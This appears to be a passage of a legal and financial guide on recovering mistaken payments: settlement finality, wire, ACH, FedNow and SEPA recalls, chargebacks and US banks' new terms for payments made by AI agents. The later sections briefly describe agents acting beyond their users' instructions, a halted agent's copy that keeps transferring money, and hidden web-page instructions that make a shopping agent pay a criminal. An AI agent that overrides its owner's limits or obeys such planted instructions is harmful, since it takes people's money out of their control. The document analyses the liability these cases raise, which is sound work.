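Suing the supplier puts the cost of the mistake on the business that received the extra money. If the company could revoke the payment, the supplier's bank would have to return the €1 million even if the supplier had already withdrawn it. Finality protects the bank from that loss, at the company's expense. That seems reasonable when the bank knew nothing of the error, since the company was better placed to prevent it.

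### The international standard

Principle 8 of the *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures* is the international standard on finality. CPMI (under its earlier name) and IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, published the principles in 2012. Principle 8 calls for "clear and certain final settlement" by the end of the value date, the day the payment or delivery is due, and preferably during the day or in real time. A system's rules should specify when settlement is final and when participants can no longer revoke unsettled orders.

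National authorities apply the principles, which are not law themselves, through their own rules. Australia's requirement for final settlement on the intended date follows the same standard.

Principle 8 leaves little room for a correction period after settlement. A payment system that let payers withdraw any payment for 24 hours would not provide final settlement by the end of the day, even if its rule was clear. A bank that wants to give customers time to catch errors therefore has to hold payments before they enter the system or give them a later value date. A company can likewise require a person to approve its agent's large payments before they go out.

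### US buyers who pay without notice

The EU directive deals with insolvency and revocation, while Article 8 of the US Uniform Commercial Code deals with the risk that someone else turns out to own the securities after a transfer is completed.

Under section 8-303, a buyer takes a security free of other people's ownership claims if the buyer gives value for it, has no notice of such a claim and obtains control of it. Section 8-502 gives similar protection to investors who hold shares through a broker, as most do. If they acquired their interest for value and without notice of another person's ownership claim, they cannot be sued on that claim, whatever legal theory the claimant uses.

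Suppose an agent mistakenly transfers 1,000 shares worth $20 each to a stranger's account. Article 8 does not protect the stranger, who gave no value for the shares, so the owner may be able to get the shares themselves back. If the stranger first sells them on an exchange for $20,000, the buyer keeps them. As with the €1 million payment, the owner can still sue the stranger, who gained from the error, for the money.

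A buyer has notice of a rival claim if they know about it, or if they know of facts pointing to a significant probability of one and deliberately avoid finding out. But an unusually low price alone will often be weak evidence that the shares belong to someone else, because the seller may simply have made a bad decision.

In the United States, federal law provides most of the protection for settled trades in bankruptcy, and Article 8 provides none. Section 546(e) of the Bankruptcy Code prevents a trustee from taking back many payments made to settle securities trades, except for certain intentionally fraudulent transfers.

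### Why one trade is hard to extract after netting

European clearing houses net each participant's trades into a single position, as NSCC does in the United States. Under the EU Settlement Finality Directive, insolvency law cannot unwind that netting, even if it would set aside one of the underlying contracts.

For example, three brokers trade the same share through a clearing house on one day, when the market price is €20. Broker A's faulty program buys 1,000 shares from broker B at €50. B then buys 1,000 shares from broker C at €20 to replace those it sold, and C buys 600 from A at €20. The table shows what each broker receives (+) and what it delivers or pays (−), with and without the mistaken trade.

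| Broker | Shares, all trades | Cash, all trades | Shares without the mistake | Cash without the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +400 | −€38,000 | −600 | +€12,000 |
| B | 0 | +€30,000 | +1,000 | −€20,000 |
| C | −400 | +€8,000 | −400 | +€8,000 |

At settlement, A receives 400 shares and pays €38,000. The mistaken trade of 1,000 shares for €50,000 isn't settled as a separate transfer, so there is no transfer to send back. To remove the trade, the clearing house would have to recalculate A's and B's positions. A would owe 600 shares instead of receiving 400, and B would owe €20,000 instead of receiving €30,000.

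If the trade were reversed after B had gone bankrupt, the clearing house would have to repay A's €50,000 and take back 1,000 shares worth €20,000, but B could not pay for them. The clearing house would lose €30,000, the same amount that A's mistake cost. A large enough loss could also fall on the clearing house's other members, who had nothing to do with the trade.

A could leave the settled positions in place and try to claim the €30,000 from B. That is harder than suing a supplier for a duplicate payment, because the clearing house has replaced the original contract between A and B, and A may not know who B is. B can also argue that it sold the shares at a price A had offered.

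A trade is much easier to remove before netting. The directive's preamble allows a system to test then whether orders comply with the system's rules. The test may catch an invalid order, but a purchase at €50 that meets every formal requirement will pass.

### Less time before settlement

The European Union is cutting the standard time between trade and settlement from two business days to one. Parliament approved the change by 612 votes to 7, with 45 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Securities settlement in the EU and central securities depositories (CSDs)* (2025). The Commission proposed starting in October 2027, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs in favour of reducing* (2025).

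If an agent mistakenly buys shares at 4 p.m. on a Thursday, the trade settles on Monday under the current two-day cycle. Under a one-day cycle it settles on Friday, possibly before the office opens, because a system's business day can include overnight settlement. An owner who finds the error at noon on Friday has until Monday under the two-day cycle but may already be too late under the one-day cycle.

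US exchanges normally rule on clearly erroneous trades by the start of the next trading day, so most of their decisions still come before settlement. Losing a day before settlement matters more for trades that two firms negotiated directly, because they can agree to cancel their instructions while the trade is unsettled. Brokers also have less time to correct a wrong quantity or account number.

Tokenised securities can remove the gap between execution and settlement. Ownership of a tokenised share is recorded as a digital token, often on a blockchain. If the money is also in token form, a program can exchange the two in a single step.

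If such a market used the US exchanges' 30-minute filing window, the window would begin after settlement. An exchange that cancelled a trade would need the buyer to return the tokens and the seller to return the money, which the seller might already have spent. The market's operator could lock both for half an hour, but then settlement would no longer be instant in practice. The operator could also keep the power to move tokens without the holder's consent, but that creates other risks.

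Instant settlement has two advantages for someone trying to contain an error. First, if each trade settles separately instead of being netted against others, the owner can identify exactly which tokens and money changed hands. Second, the buyer normally needs the money in advance, which limits the size of a mistaken purchase. An agent with €100,000 in its account and no credit cannot buy €5 million of shares, whereas a broker that collects payment the next day might let it.

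But the agent can trade with the same money repeatedly. If it loses 2 percent each time it buys and resells, 50 rounds reduce €100,000 to about €36,400. With instant settlement, it could complete all 50 rounds within minutes, and every trade would be final.

### Replacing the directive

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to replace the directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. Its *Proposal for a Regulation on settlement finality* (2025) argues that governments have turned the directive into 27 sets of national rules. These differ on which systems and securities qualify and on when an order becomes irrevocable, so a bank that settles across borders may have to pay for legal advice on each set.

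The need for a full replacement is less clear than this suggests. The Commission concluded in a 2023 review that the directive worked well and needed no major overhaul, and some firms said the same in a 2025 consultation. The Commission's internal review board also gave the proposal's impact assessment a negative opinion before accepting a revised version. Still, the Commission had noted in its 2023 review that new technology created legal uncertainty and that cross-border cases were difficult, and a single regulation would address both.

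Each system would continue to set its own moments of entry and irrevocability, but under common principles. The moment of entry would have to take account of when the system received and registered the order. For irrevocability, the system would have to take account of when it confirmed the order and could no longer reverse the processing. The Commission rejected identical moments for every system because they would make some systems less efficient.

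The proposal also adds a third moment, final settlement, which the directive does not define. The definition is close to CPMI's.

The draft requires systems that run on a blockchain to have "deterministic and legally enforceable finality moments", meaning that a transfer must become final at a definite point. But it also lets EU authorities write standards for systems where finality is only a matter of probability, as on Bitcoin. The two provisions are hard to reconcile. Bitcoin is unlikely to qualify anyway, because a system needs an operator that can apply for designation and take responsibility for following the rules.

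The basic position would stay the same for someone who has made a mistaken payment. The new preamble again preserves claims for recovery after fraud or technical error, as long as they do not unwind netting or revoke the order. The owner of a faulty agent might more easily learn when the chance to cancel had passed, but would not get more time to cancel.

The regulation is not yet law. Giovanni Crosetto, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the text, wants the authorities to define the three moments for systems outside the EU, instead of requiring those systems to specify them in their own rules (van den Bogart, 2026, *European Parliament ECON Committee publishes draft reports on MISP package*). Other members' amendments appeared in August (MLex, 2026, *EU settlement-finality overhaul amendments unveiled by European Parliament*), and the committee scheduled its vote for 1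 December 2026.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed the key elements of its position on the wider package of financial reforms on 9 October. It must still formally adopt that position, and talks with Parliament can begin only once Parliament has its own, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026). The 1998 directive continues to apply until the two agree on a text and it takes effect.

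## Recalling a bank transfer

Once a mistaken transfer has reached the recipient's bank, the payer usually has to ask for the money back, and the bank, the recipient or both can refuse. The main exception is ACH, the US batch network, where the payer can debit the recipient's account with a second transaction without asking first. Each system has its own deadlines and permitted grounds for reclaiming a payment, so the owner of a halted agent needs to know which system carried each payment.

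### US wire transfers

Under section 4A-211 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a customer's right to cancel a wire unilaterally ends when their bank accepts the order by carrying it out. On Fedwire the money usually reaches the recipient's bank within moments, so customers can count on this right only for wires still in a queue, such as those with a future date.

Once the recipient's bank has accepted the payment order, it can be cancelled only if that bank agrees and the statute permits it. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, the statute permits cancellation if nobody authorised the order, or if the sender mistakenly issued a duplicate, paid someone not entitled to the money, or paid more than the recipient was entitled to.

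Suppose an agent wires a $50,000 deposit for a machine that the agent's owner no longer wants. If the contract is valid, the supplier was entitled to the deposit, so the banks cannot cancel the wire even if they are willing. A payment system's rules cannot add grounds for cancellation either. The supplier can still choose to refund the deposit with a new payment.

A bank that agrees to cancel a transfer takes a risk, because it can recover the money from the recipient only as far as the law on mistaken payments allows. The statute therefore makes the sender liable for the bank's losses and legal fees, even if the cancellation fails, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. This helps explain why banks want a written promise to cover any liability before they return a wire.

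Section 4A-205 can shift the loss to the customer's own bank if the two have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors, such as a check for repeated invoice numbers. The customer must prove that it followed the procedure and that the error would have been caught had the bank followed it too. The customer then does not have to pay for a duplicate, a payment to the wrong recipient or the excess in an overpayment, and the bank has to pursue the recipient.

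The customer must report the error within a reasonable time after the bank notifies it of the payment, and within 90 days at the latest, or bear any loss the delay causes. A procedure that checks only who sent the order does not count as error detection, so a company that lets an agent send wires should ask its bank for one that also looks for duplicates.

### ACH reversals

An ACH reversal is a new transaction in the opposite direction. If the original payment pushed money to the recipient, the reversal pulls it back out. Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement* lists the permitted reasons:

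- The payment was a duplicate.
- It went to the wrong recipient.
- The amount was wrong.
- The date was wrong, meaning that a debit was earlier or a credit later than intended.
- It was one of certain wage payments connected with an employee's departure.

The reversal must reach the recipient's bank within five banking days after the mistaken payment settles. If the payment settles on a Friday, the deadline is normally the following Friday. The sender must also make a reasonable attempt to notify the recipient by the day the reversal settles, according to The Clearing House (2021), the bank-owned company that runs the RTP network.

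A reversal has to be for the full original amount. A company that paid $5,000 instead of $500 must reverse the $5,000 and send a new payment of $500.

The recipient's bank does not have to process a reversal and may return it if the account lacks the money, according to Nacha (2024). The Clearing House dealt with a case in which a company had sent duplicate payments and the reversal was returned for this reason. The company could try again, but the new attempt had to arrive within the same five days.

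Letting an agent send reversals on its own would be unwise. A bank may return any reversal that has no permitted reason, and Nacha can impose penalties of up to $500,000 per occurrence for wilful or reckless violations that involve at least 500 transactions, or several transactions totalling at least $500,000. An agent that tried to correct an error by reversing everything it had sent might reach those thresholds in minutes.

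After five days, the sender's bank can still request the return of a payment for any reason. The recipient's bank may refuse, but must report its decision or the status of the request within ten banking days, according to the current rules reprinted in Nacha's *Proposed Modifications to the Rules* (2026). If the recipient declines the payment, however, their bank must generally return it, provided the account holds enough money and the bank has no claim to that money.

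### FedNow and RTP return requests

FedNow and RTP don't support debits, so they have no equivalent of the ACH reversal. On FedNow, the sender's bank sends a return request, which asks the recipient's bank to send back all or part of a settled payment. The Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026) call for the sender's bank to make the request within 60 calendar days of settlement, except in cases of fraud.

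The recipient's bank decides whether to return the money. The procedures strongly recommend an answer by midnight Eastern Time on the next business day, or within ten business days if the bank needs to investigate. If it agrees, it sends the money back as a new payment, which takes seconds.

Article 4A also governs FedNow transfers, according to the copy of the federal rules on CustomsMobile. A bank therefore needs one of the same grounds to cancel the original payment as it would for a wire, but it can send the money back without one if the recipient is willing to return it.

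RTP works in much the same way. The sender's bank can request a return, but the recipient's bank does not have to grant it.

### Euro transfers

Transfers within the Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA) follow rulebooks from the European Payments Council, an association of payment providers. The rulebooks set out two procedures for recalling a transfer, which have confusingly similar names and apply to different types of mistake.

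A Recall covers only duplicate transfers, erroneous transfers caused by technical problems, and fraud. The European Payments Council's *SEPA Credit Transfer Scheme Rulebook 2025 Version 1.0* (2024) gives the sender's bank ten business days to send a Recall, or 13 months in cases of fraud. The recipient's bank must answer within 15 business days. Depending on national law and its contract with the recipient, that bank may be able to debit the recipient's account immediately or may need the recipient's permission.

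The sender can make a Request for Recall by the Originator for other reasons, including a wrong account number or amount, up to 13 months after the original debit. The recipient must consent, and the sender's bank must warn the sender that the request may fail. The grounds and deadlines are the same for ordinary and instant transfers, according to a comparison in the European Payments Council's *Clarification Paper on SEPA Credit Transfer and SEPA Instant Credit Transfer Scheme* (2025).

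Two errors that cost the same can therefore have different remedies. If an agent pays a €1,000 invoice twice, its owner's bank can send a Recall, and the recipient's bank may be able to return the second €1,000 without asking the recipient. If the agent instead pays €2,000 once, the owner needs the recipient's consent to recover the extra €1,000. Blaming a software fault probably won't help, because the European Payments Council's *Guidance On Reason Codes For SCT Inst R-transactions* (2024) lists technical error as a possible cause of a wrong amount but still assigns wrong amounts to the procedure that requires consent.

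The sender's bank can use each procedure only once per transfer, so it is worth checking the details before sending.

*SEPA Credit Transfer Reversal AOS Short Presentation* (2025), from the French banking standards body CFONB, describes a Recall as a request for a refund that involves a lot of manual work. The Recall does not itself move any money. French banks can join an additional scheme for reversing transfers after a processing error by a bank on the sender's side, but it does not appear to cover a mistake by a customer's agent.

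The current version of the rulebook, 1.1, made no change to these rules, according to the European Payments Council.

### Cross-border transfers

An international transfer may pass through several banks, which exchange instructions over SWIFT, a messaging network. SWIFT does not move the money itself, so a cancellation message sent over it is only a request.

Each payment carries a unique reference that stays with it from bank to bank. With SWIFT's stop-and-recall service, the sender's bank submits one request quoting that reference, and the network sends the request to the bank that currently has the payment. A bank that has not yet passed the payment on may be able to stop it. If the recipient's bank has already credited the account, local law and the bank's contract with the recipient determine whether it can take the money back without the recipient's permission.

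A time difference sometimes gives the sender longer to recall a payment. If a New York company sends a wire at 6 p.m. to a bank in Frankfurt, where it is midnight, the payment may wait until morning. If a bank has already converted the money into another currency, the sender may get back a different amount because of fees and exchange-rate changes.

### The rules in one table

| Route | Permitted grounds | Deadline | Whose consent |
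|---|---|---|---|
| US wire, before the sender's bank accepts | Any | In time for the bank to act | Nobody's |
| US wire, after the recipient's bank accepts | Duplicate, recipient not entitled, overpayment, unauthorised order | No fixed number of days | Recipient's bank, and any bank in between |
| ACH reversal | Duplicate, wrong recipient, amount or date, some final wages | Five banking days after settlement | Nobody's in advance, but the recipient's bank may return it |
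| ACH return request | Any | No fixed number of days | Recipient's bank |
| FedNow or RTP return request | Sender gives a reason | On FedNow, 60 days after settlement, except for fraud | Recipient's bank |
| SEPA Recall | Duplicate, technical problem, fraud | Ten business days, or 13 months for fraud | Recipient's bank, and in some cases the recipient |
| SEPA Request for Recall | Wrong account, wrong amount, any other reason | 13 months | Recipient |
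| SWIFT cancellation request | Depends on local law and the banks | Preferably before the recipient's bank credits the account | The bank that has the payment, and often the recipient |

### A $120,000 payroll sent twice

Suppose a company pays 40 employees $3,000 each, or $120,000 in total, in an ACH file that settles on Friday. Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* describes a rule that took effect in September 2026 and requires the employees' banks to make the money available by 9 a.m. that day. At 2 p.m. the payroll program cannot find a confirmation, treats the file as failed and sends the payroll again as 40 FedNow payments. The company notices at 3 p.m.

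If the program had sent the second payroll as another ACH file, due to settle on Monday, the company could have asked its bank to withdraw the file before the bank passed it to the network. Failing that, the company could have sent 40 reversals, which are permitted for duplicate payments and would have had to arrive by the following Monday. If 36 employees still had the money and their banks processed the reversals, the company would have recovered $108,000 without any employee's agreement. It could have tried the other four accounts again before the same deadline.

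On FedNow, the 40 payments were complete within seconds. The company's bank has to send 40 return requests, and each employee's bank decides separately whether to agree. The recommended deadline for a first answer is midnight on Monday, which gives the employees the weekend to spend the money. Even if the same 36 employees still have it, the company recovers only what their banks agree to return, and some banks will want the employee's permission first. If 20 requests succeed, the company gets back $60,000.

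If the company instead reversed the original ACH payments so that employees were paid only once, an employee's bank could reasonably return the reversal as improper. The ACH file was correct and came first. Nacha's rule covers duplicate ACH transactions, and the FedNow payments were not ACH transactions.

It would be safer to ask the employees to decline the ACH payment, since their banks would then generally have to return it. The company could also agree with them to count the extra $3,000 toward their next wages, although employment law may restrict deductions made without consent. An employer has this option because it will soon owe the same people money again, whereas the owner of an agent that had paid 40 strangers would have no future payments to deduct the money from.

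### How recalls fail

Many recalls come too late, because the recipient has already spent or moved the money. The sender then has to pursue the recipient directly, and the bank's reply may not show whether that is worthwhile. In some SEPA countries, data-protection law prevents a bank from disclosing that an account lacks funds. The European Payments Council advises banks in those countries to use the code for a customer's refusal instead, so a sender who receives that code cannot tell whether the recipient is keeping the money or no longer has it.

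The recipient may also refuse. For example, a supplier might treat a duplicate payment as settling an older unpaid invoice. Under the SEPA rules, a recipient who does not reply within 15 business days has in effect refused. The sender may then have to sue, as Citibank did after mistakenly paying lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon. If the sender used the wrong account number, EU law requires the sender's bank to make reasonable efforts to recover the money. If those efforts fail and the sender asks in writing, the bank must provide the information it has that is relevant to a legal claim.

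Banks are cautious about returning money without the recipient's consent, even in cases of fraud. Spanish banks proposed a rule for sending back any stolen money still in the recipient's account. A working group at the European Payments Council sympathised, but replied that EU legislation would first have to allow the recipient's bank to do this on its own authority.

Some mistakes do not qualify for the stronger procedures. If an agent orders goods that nobody needs and pays the correct price to the correct supplier, the owner cannot use an ACH reversal or a SEPA Recall. The owner can still make a more general request, which depends on consent, or negotiate with the supplier. A consumer who never authorised the payment may have separate rights.

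The payment systems' rules set deadlines for answering recalls but give no recovery rates. The owner of a faulty agent can still roughly judge the chance of getting the money back by who received it. A regular supplier that wants more business has more reason to return a duplicate payment than a stranger, who may have none.

### Checking the payee's name before sending

A SEPA instant payment must go through within ten seconds, and the scheme no longer sets a maximum amount, according to Payment Expert (2026). An agent could therefore send €500,000 to the wrong account before anyone had read the first alert. The owner would need the recipient's consent to get the money back, because a wrong account number is not a ground for a Recall. The most reliable protection is to catch the error before the payment is sent.

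Checking the payee's name tests whether the account belongs to the intended person or company. Without this check, the name on a payment may have no effect, because section 4A-207 of the Uniform Commercial Code lets a recipient's bank rely on the account number alone if it does not know that the name and number refer to different people or companies. If an agent enters the right supplier's name with another company's account number, the other company gets the money.

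Several European countries had adopted or proposed measures to protect payers from paying an unintended recipient before the European Union acted, according to its *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024). The regulation required euro-area banks to check recipients' names from October 2025, for both ordinary and instant transfers. The payer's bank sends the name and account number to the recipient's bank, which compares them with its records. Within seconds, the payer learns whether they match, nearly match or do not match, and for a near match also sees the name on the account.

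A payer who sends the money despite a warning normally bears the loss if it goes to the wrong account. If the payer's bank fails to carry out the check properly and the money goes to the wrong account as a result, the bank has to refund the payer.

A sensible rule for a company that uses an agent is to hold any payment without a full match until a person has reviewed it. If the agent confirms the payment after every warning, the company gets no benefit from the check and weakens any later claim against the bank. Businesses can also opt out of the check when they submit many payments as a single package, as they often do with payroll. This saves time, but an agent could then pay a whole file of wrong accounts without receiving a warning.

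Name checks do not catch duplicate payments or wrong amounts. In the payroll example, all 40 names would have matched both times. The company could prevent duplicate wage payments by giving each one a unique reference and blocking any second payment with the same reference, including one sent through a different payment system.

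## Disputing a card or account payment made by an AI agent

A bank recall usually depends on the recipient agreeing to return the money. A card payment is easier to get back because the customer's bank can reclaim it through a chargeback without the shop's consent. The shop then has to show why it should keep the money.

The customer still needs a ground that the card network recognises, and most grounds concern mistakes by the shop. If an AI agent orders the wrong thing and the shop delivers it, the customer can often argue only that the agent had no authority to buy it. US law makes that argument difficult for anyone who gave the agent their card details or password.

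### How a chargeback works

Suppose an agent pays a shop $350 by credit card for a printer. The shop promises delivery by 10 March, but the printer never arrives. The customer should first ask the shop for a refund, because this is quicker and the bank will usually expect it. If that fails, the dispute goes through up to five steps. The time limits here are those Visa has typically applied, and card networks revise them from time to time.

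1. The cardholder reports the problem to the bank that issued the card. Visa generally allows 120 days, which in this case run from the promised delivery date and end on 8 July.
2. The cardholder's bank checks that the claim fits a recognised ground and files it. The network moves $350 from the shop's bank to the cardholder's bank, which often credits the customer provisionally.
3. The shop's bank takes the $350 from the shop, usually with a fee. The shop has up to about 30 days to accept the loss or send evidence, such as a delivery receipt.
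4. If the evidence doesn't persuade the cardholder's bank, it has about 30 days to open pre-arbitration, a last attempt to settle. The shop's bank then has about 30 days to answer.
5. The cardholder's bank can ask the network to arbitrate, normally within ten days. The losing bank pays the disputed amount and fees of several hundred dollars.

A fully contested dispute can therefore last more than three months. For a $350 printer, the fees could exceed the amount in dispute, so one side will usually give up before arbitration. If the cardholder claims the payment was unauthorised, Visa skips the third step, and the shop's bank has to contest the claim through pre-arbitration.

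Visa processed 106 million disputes worldwide in 2025, 35 percent more than in 2019, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026).

Chargeback rules are agreements between banks and the card network, but US consumers also have legal rights against their own bank. Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit, gives a credit-card holder 60 days from when the bank sends the first statement showing a charge to dispute it in writing. The bank must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles and at most 90 days, and the customer can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime.

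Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts, and it also gives the consumer 60 days from the statement to report an error. The bank then has ten business days to investigate, or longer if it provisionally credits the money. The bank owes the consumer any refund that either regulation requires, even if it loses the chargeback.

A company whose AI agent misuses a business card has fewer rights, because these dispute procedures cover only consumers. It has to rely on the card network's rules and its contract with the bank.

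### Which ground fits an agent's mistake

A cardholder seeking a chargeback can make three main kinds of claim: that nobody with authority made the payment, that the shop failed to deliver what it sold, or that someone processed the payment incorrectly. Suppose a customer told an agent to buy one black-and-white printer for no more than $400.

| What happened | Ground that probably fits |
|---|---|
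| The agent ordered a $350 colour printer, and it arrived | None |
| The shop advertised a wireless printer but sent one with no wireless connection | Not as described |
| The agent accepted a price of $900 | None |
| The agent accepted a price of $350, but the shop charged $530 | Processing error (wrong amount) |
| The agent placed two orders, and two printers arrived | None |
| The agent placed one order, but the shop charged for it twice | Processing error (duplicate) |
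| The agent paid a fake shop, and nothing arrived | Not received |
| A thief stole the card details and used them | Unauthorised |

Chargebacks work well against bad merchants but poorly when an agent buys the wrong thing from a good one. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, gives the example of an agent that may spend up to $500 with travel companies and books the wrong flight. The account is valid, the payment is within the limit and the merchant processes it correctly, so a dispute system that checks only whether the cardholder authorised the payment would find no error.

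Double purchases can be harder to classify. An agent that receives no confirmation may send the same order again. If both attempts carry the same order reference and the shop charges for each, the customer can reasonably argue that the shop processed one order twice. If the references differ, the shop has two valid orders and no obvious reason to suspect a mistake.

Returning a wrong or surplus item is often the best remedy. If the shop accepts returns, the customer gets back the $350, perhaps less the postage. If the shop takes the printer back but doesn't pay the refund it owes, the customer has grounds for a chargeback. The customer may also have grounds if the shop didn't disclose a restrictive refund policy before the sale. It is less clear whether showing the policy to an agent counts as disclosing it to the customer. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* advises merchants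 to show their terms to the user before the agent completes the purchase.

Regulation Z gives credit-card customers somewhat broader grounds for a dispute, because they can contest charges for goods that they did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. A customer who refuses the colour printer at the door has a better case than one who has already used it. The official commentary excludes complaints about the quality of goods that the customer has accepted, and state law determines what counts as acceptance.

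Goodwin expects that some customers who merely dislike an agent's choice will claim that the goods were not delivered or that they did not accept them. But a customer who says a delivered printer never arrived is making a false claim, and the shop can probably defeat it with the delivery receipt.

A customer who cancels an unwanted subscription can dispute any charges the supplier makes to the card afterwards, but the earlier charges will probably stand.

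### When an agent counts as authorised

Both regulations limit a consumer's losses from unauthorised payments, often to $50, but they define "unauthorised" differently. The difference matters if the agent had permission to pay but exceeded it.

Under Regulation Z, a credit-card payment is unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit from it. Actual authority is the permission the cardholder gave. Implied authority covers what goes with that permission, such as paying for delivery. Apparent authority exists when something the cardholder did lets the shop reasonably believe that the person had permission.

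In the printer example, the agent had no actual authority to spend $900. But the shop saw a working card number and the correct billing address, which the customer had given the agent for shopping. A shop that could not have known about the $400 limit can argue that the agent had apparent authority. Goodwin concludes that the standard "arguably covers" an agent acting outside its actual authority.

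This approach already applies to people under the official commentary on Regulation Z. A cardholder who lends a card to a relative or coworker is liable even for purchases the cardholder didn't permit, until the cardholder tells the bank that this person may no longer use the card.

Regulation E's definition of an unauthorised transfer refers only to actual authority, but it excludes any transfer by a person to whom the consumer gave a card, password or other means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. This exclusion applies whatever the shop believed. If the customer gave the agent a debit card number, the $900 purchase probably counts as authorised, even though it exceeded the $400 limit.

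This makes it very important to notify the bank after halting an agent. Suppose a customer stops an agent at 2 p.m., but a second copy that is still logged in transfers $500 out of the customer's account at 3 p.m. The customer calls the bank at 4 p.m., and the copy transfers another $700 at 6 p.m. The customer will probably have to bear the $500 loss, because they had not yet told the bank that the agent was no longer authorized, but they have a good claim for most or all of the $700.

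Companies are in a weaker position under Article 4A, the state law on wires and most business transfers. If the bank and the company have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the company is generally bound by a payment order even if nobody authorised it. An agent that logs in with the company's credentials will normally pass the procedure.

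The law firm Goodwin regards liability between a customer and their bank as largely settled, because someone who hands credentials to a third party, "human or AI", is responsible for what follows. But CBA, the trade association for US consumer banks, considers it uncertain how the existing rules apply to agents. According to *Bankerna*, a Swedish report on the banks' new terms (Colliander, 2026), no court or regulator has yet decided whether an AI agent counts as an authorised user under Regulation E.

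The question is difficult partly because both regulations refer to a payment by a "person" other than the consumer, and software is not usually a legal person. A consumer could therefore argue that Regulation E's exclusion does not apply to an agent. The bank could reply that the agent is only a tool, so the purchase is the consumer's own. Goodwin's view seems the better prediction when an agent has merely misjudged a purchase, since the customer loses on either reading. It is less convincing when a criminal has taken control of the agent.

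### What the card networks have added

Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026) report in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* that Visa released a framework for payments by agents on 18 April 2026. According to Goodwin, Visa requires a company that lets customers buy through agents to register with the network, verify the customer's instruction, apply controls that match the permission the customer gave, and keep records of each transaction.

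In the printer example, a registered provider should have set the $400 limit as a control on the payment, which should have blocked the $900 purchase. If the purchase went through anyway, the provider's records would help show who was at fault. Following the network's rules probably protects the provider from network fines, but the customer can still sue the provider for breaking their contract or exceeding the authority the customer gave it.

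American Express went further in April 2026 by launching Agent Purchase Protection, which covers only errors made by registered agents. State of AI, a website that tracks the industry, describes it as the first explicit consumer protection for purchases by AI agents.

Registration matters for other cards too. Mastercard's Agent Pay lets approved agents make card payments, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. A customer who types a card number into an unregistered agent, or a company that builds its own agent, may get none of these protections.

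### The banks' new terms

In autumn 2026, several large US banks changed their terms or warned customers about agents after finding outside agents logged in to customer accounts, usually because the customer had shared a password. Some agents appeared to act independently of their users' instructions, and many banks could not tell whether a user had directed an agent's actions, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Morgan Stanley began blocking outside agents, though it said it had not seen rogue ones on its platforms.

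The following table combines details from Colliander and from The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026).

| Bank | Date in 2026 | Position on outside agents |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 27 October | Bans third parties from logging in with a customer's credentials; a customer who allows it anyway bears all losses |
| Bank of America | 27 October | Warned customers not to give agents their login details |
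| Citi | Mid-November | Treats an agent's transactions as approved by the customer, who also bears the loss if someone hacks the agent |
| PNC | Mid-November | Restricts transfers and payments by unauthorised agents |
| Citizens | By 23 November | Emailed customers a similar message about responsibility |
| Wells Fargo | 24 November | Treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own and expects proof when the customer revokes access |

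Under the May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), a customer who gives another person access authorises every transaction that person makes, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibits this. The bank's summary of the November changes, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), extends a similar approach to software, warning that requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you".

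*Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a new Section 15, under which Wells Fargo considers an agent's transactions "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". The bank does not review what agents do, and the customer bears the risk even if someone manipulates the agent with false information. The definition of an agent is so broad that it could include a simple scheduled bookkeeping script.

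Customers must also revoke an agent's access in time, keep evidence that they did so and show it to the bank on request. They remain responsible until they notify the bank. A spokesperson said that customers can give and withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank cannot see it. That is a fair reason to require notice, but it doesn't fully explain why customers should also have to keep proof.

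Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if the customer has told the agent to stop and can prove it, but the agent carries on. Under Wells Fargo's terms, the answer seems to depend on whether the customer also told the bank. A customer who tells an agent to stop should therefore also notify the bank in a way that leaves a record, and note the time.

JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of Use* for its websites class agents designed to get round its restrictions as "unauthorized entry and use". A customer who lets an outside agent in is still responsible for what it does, because the customer has allowed it to use the account even if the bank has not allowed it onto the website. Showing that the bank had banned the agent therefore does not by itself make a bad payment unauthorised.

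### How far the terms can go

The terms cannot remove consumers' federal rights, and both Wells Fargo and JPMorgan acknowledge that the law limits their disclaimers. The statute behind Regulation E forbids agreements that waive a consumer's rights under it. If a dispute reaches court, the bank has to prove that a transfer was authorised. A customer who told Wells Fargo that an agent's access had ended might therefore still win, even after losing the evidence of revoking it.

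Citi's term on hacked agents is probably the most vulnerable to legal challenge. If a thief steals a customer's password from an AI company and empties the account, the customer never gave the thief access. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a bank cannot increase a consumer's liability for carelessness, even if the consumer wrote their PIN on the card. There seems to be little reason to treat sharing a password with a chatbot more harshly.

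Who bears the loss is less clear when a criminal deceives the agent without stealing the password. For example, the criminal might hide instructions in a web page to make a shopping agent send $500 to the criminal's account. The bank could compare this with a scam in which the customer makes the transfer personally, which usually counts as authorised. The customer could reply that the criminal in effect started the transfer, without permission. Wells Fargo's terms place this loss on the customer, but a court might not.

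Zero-liability promises help only if the agent's payment counts as unauthorised. Wells Fargo, for example, will not hold customers responsible for unauthorised card transactions that they report promptly.

Business customers have much less protection against the terms of their account agreements, because Regulation E does not cover their accounts. A company that gives an agent its online banking password should assume the bank will enforce the agreement as written.

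### Who should pay

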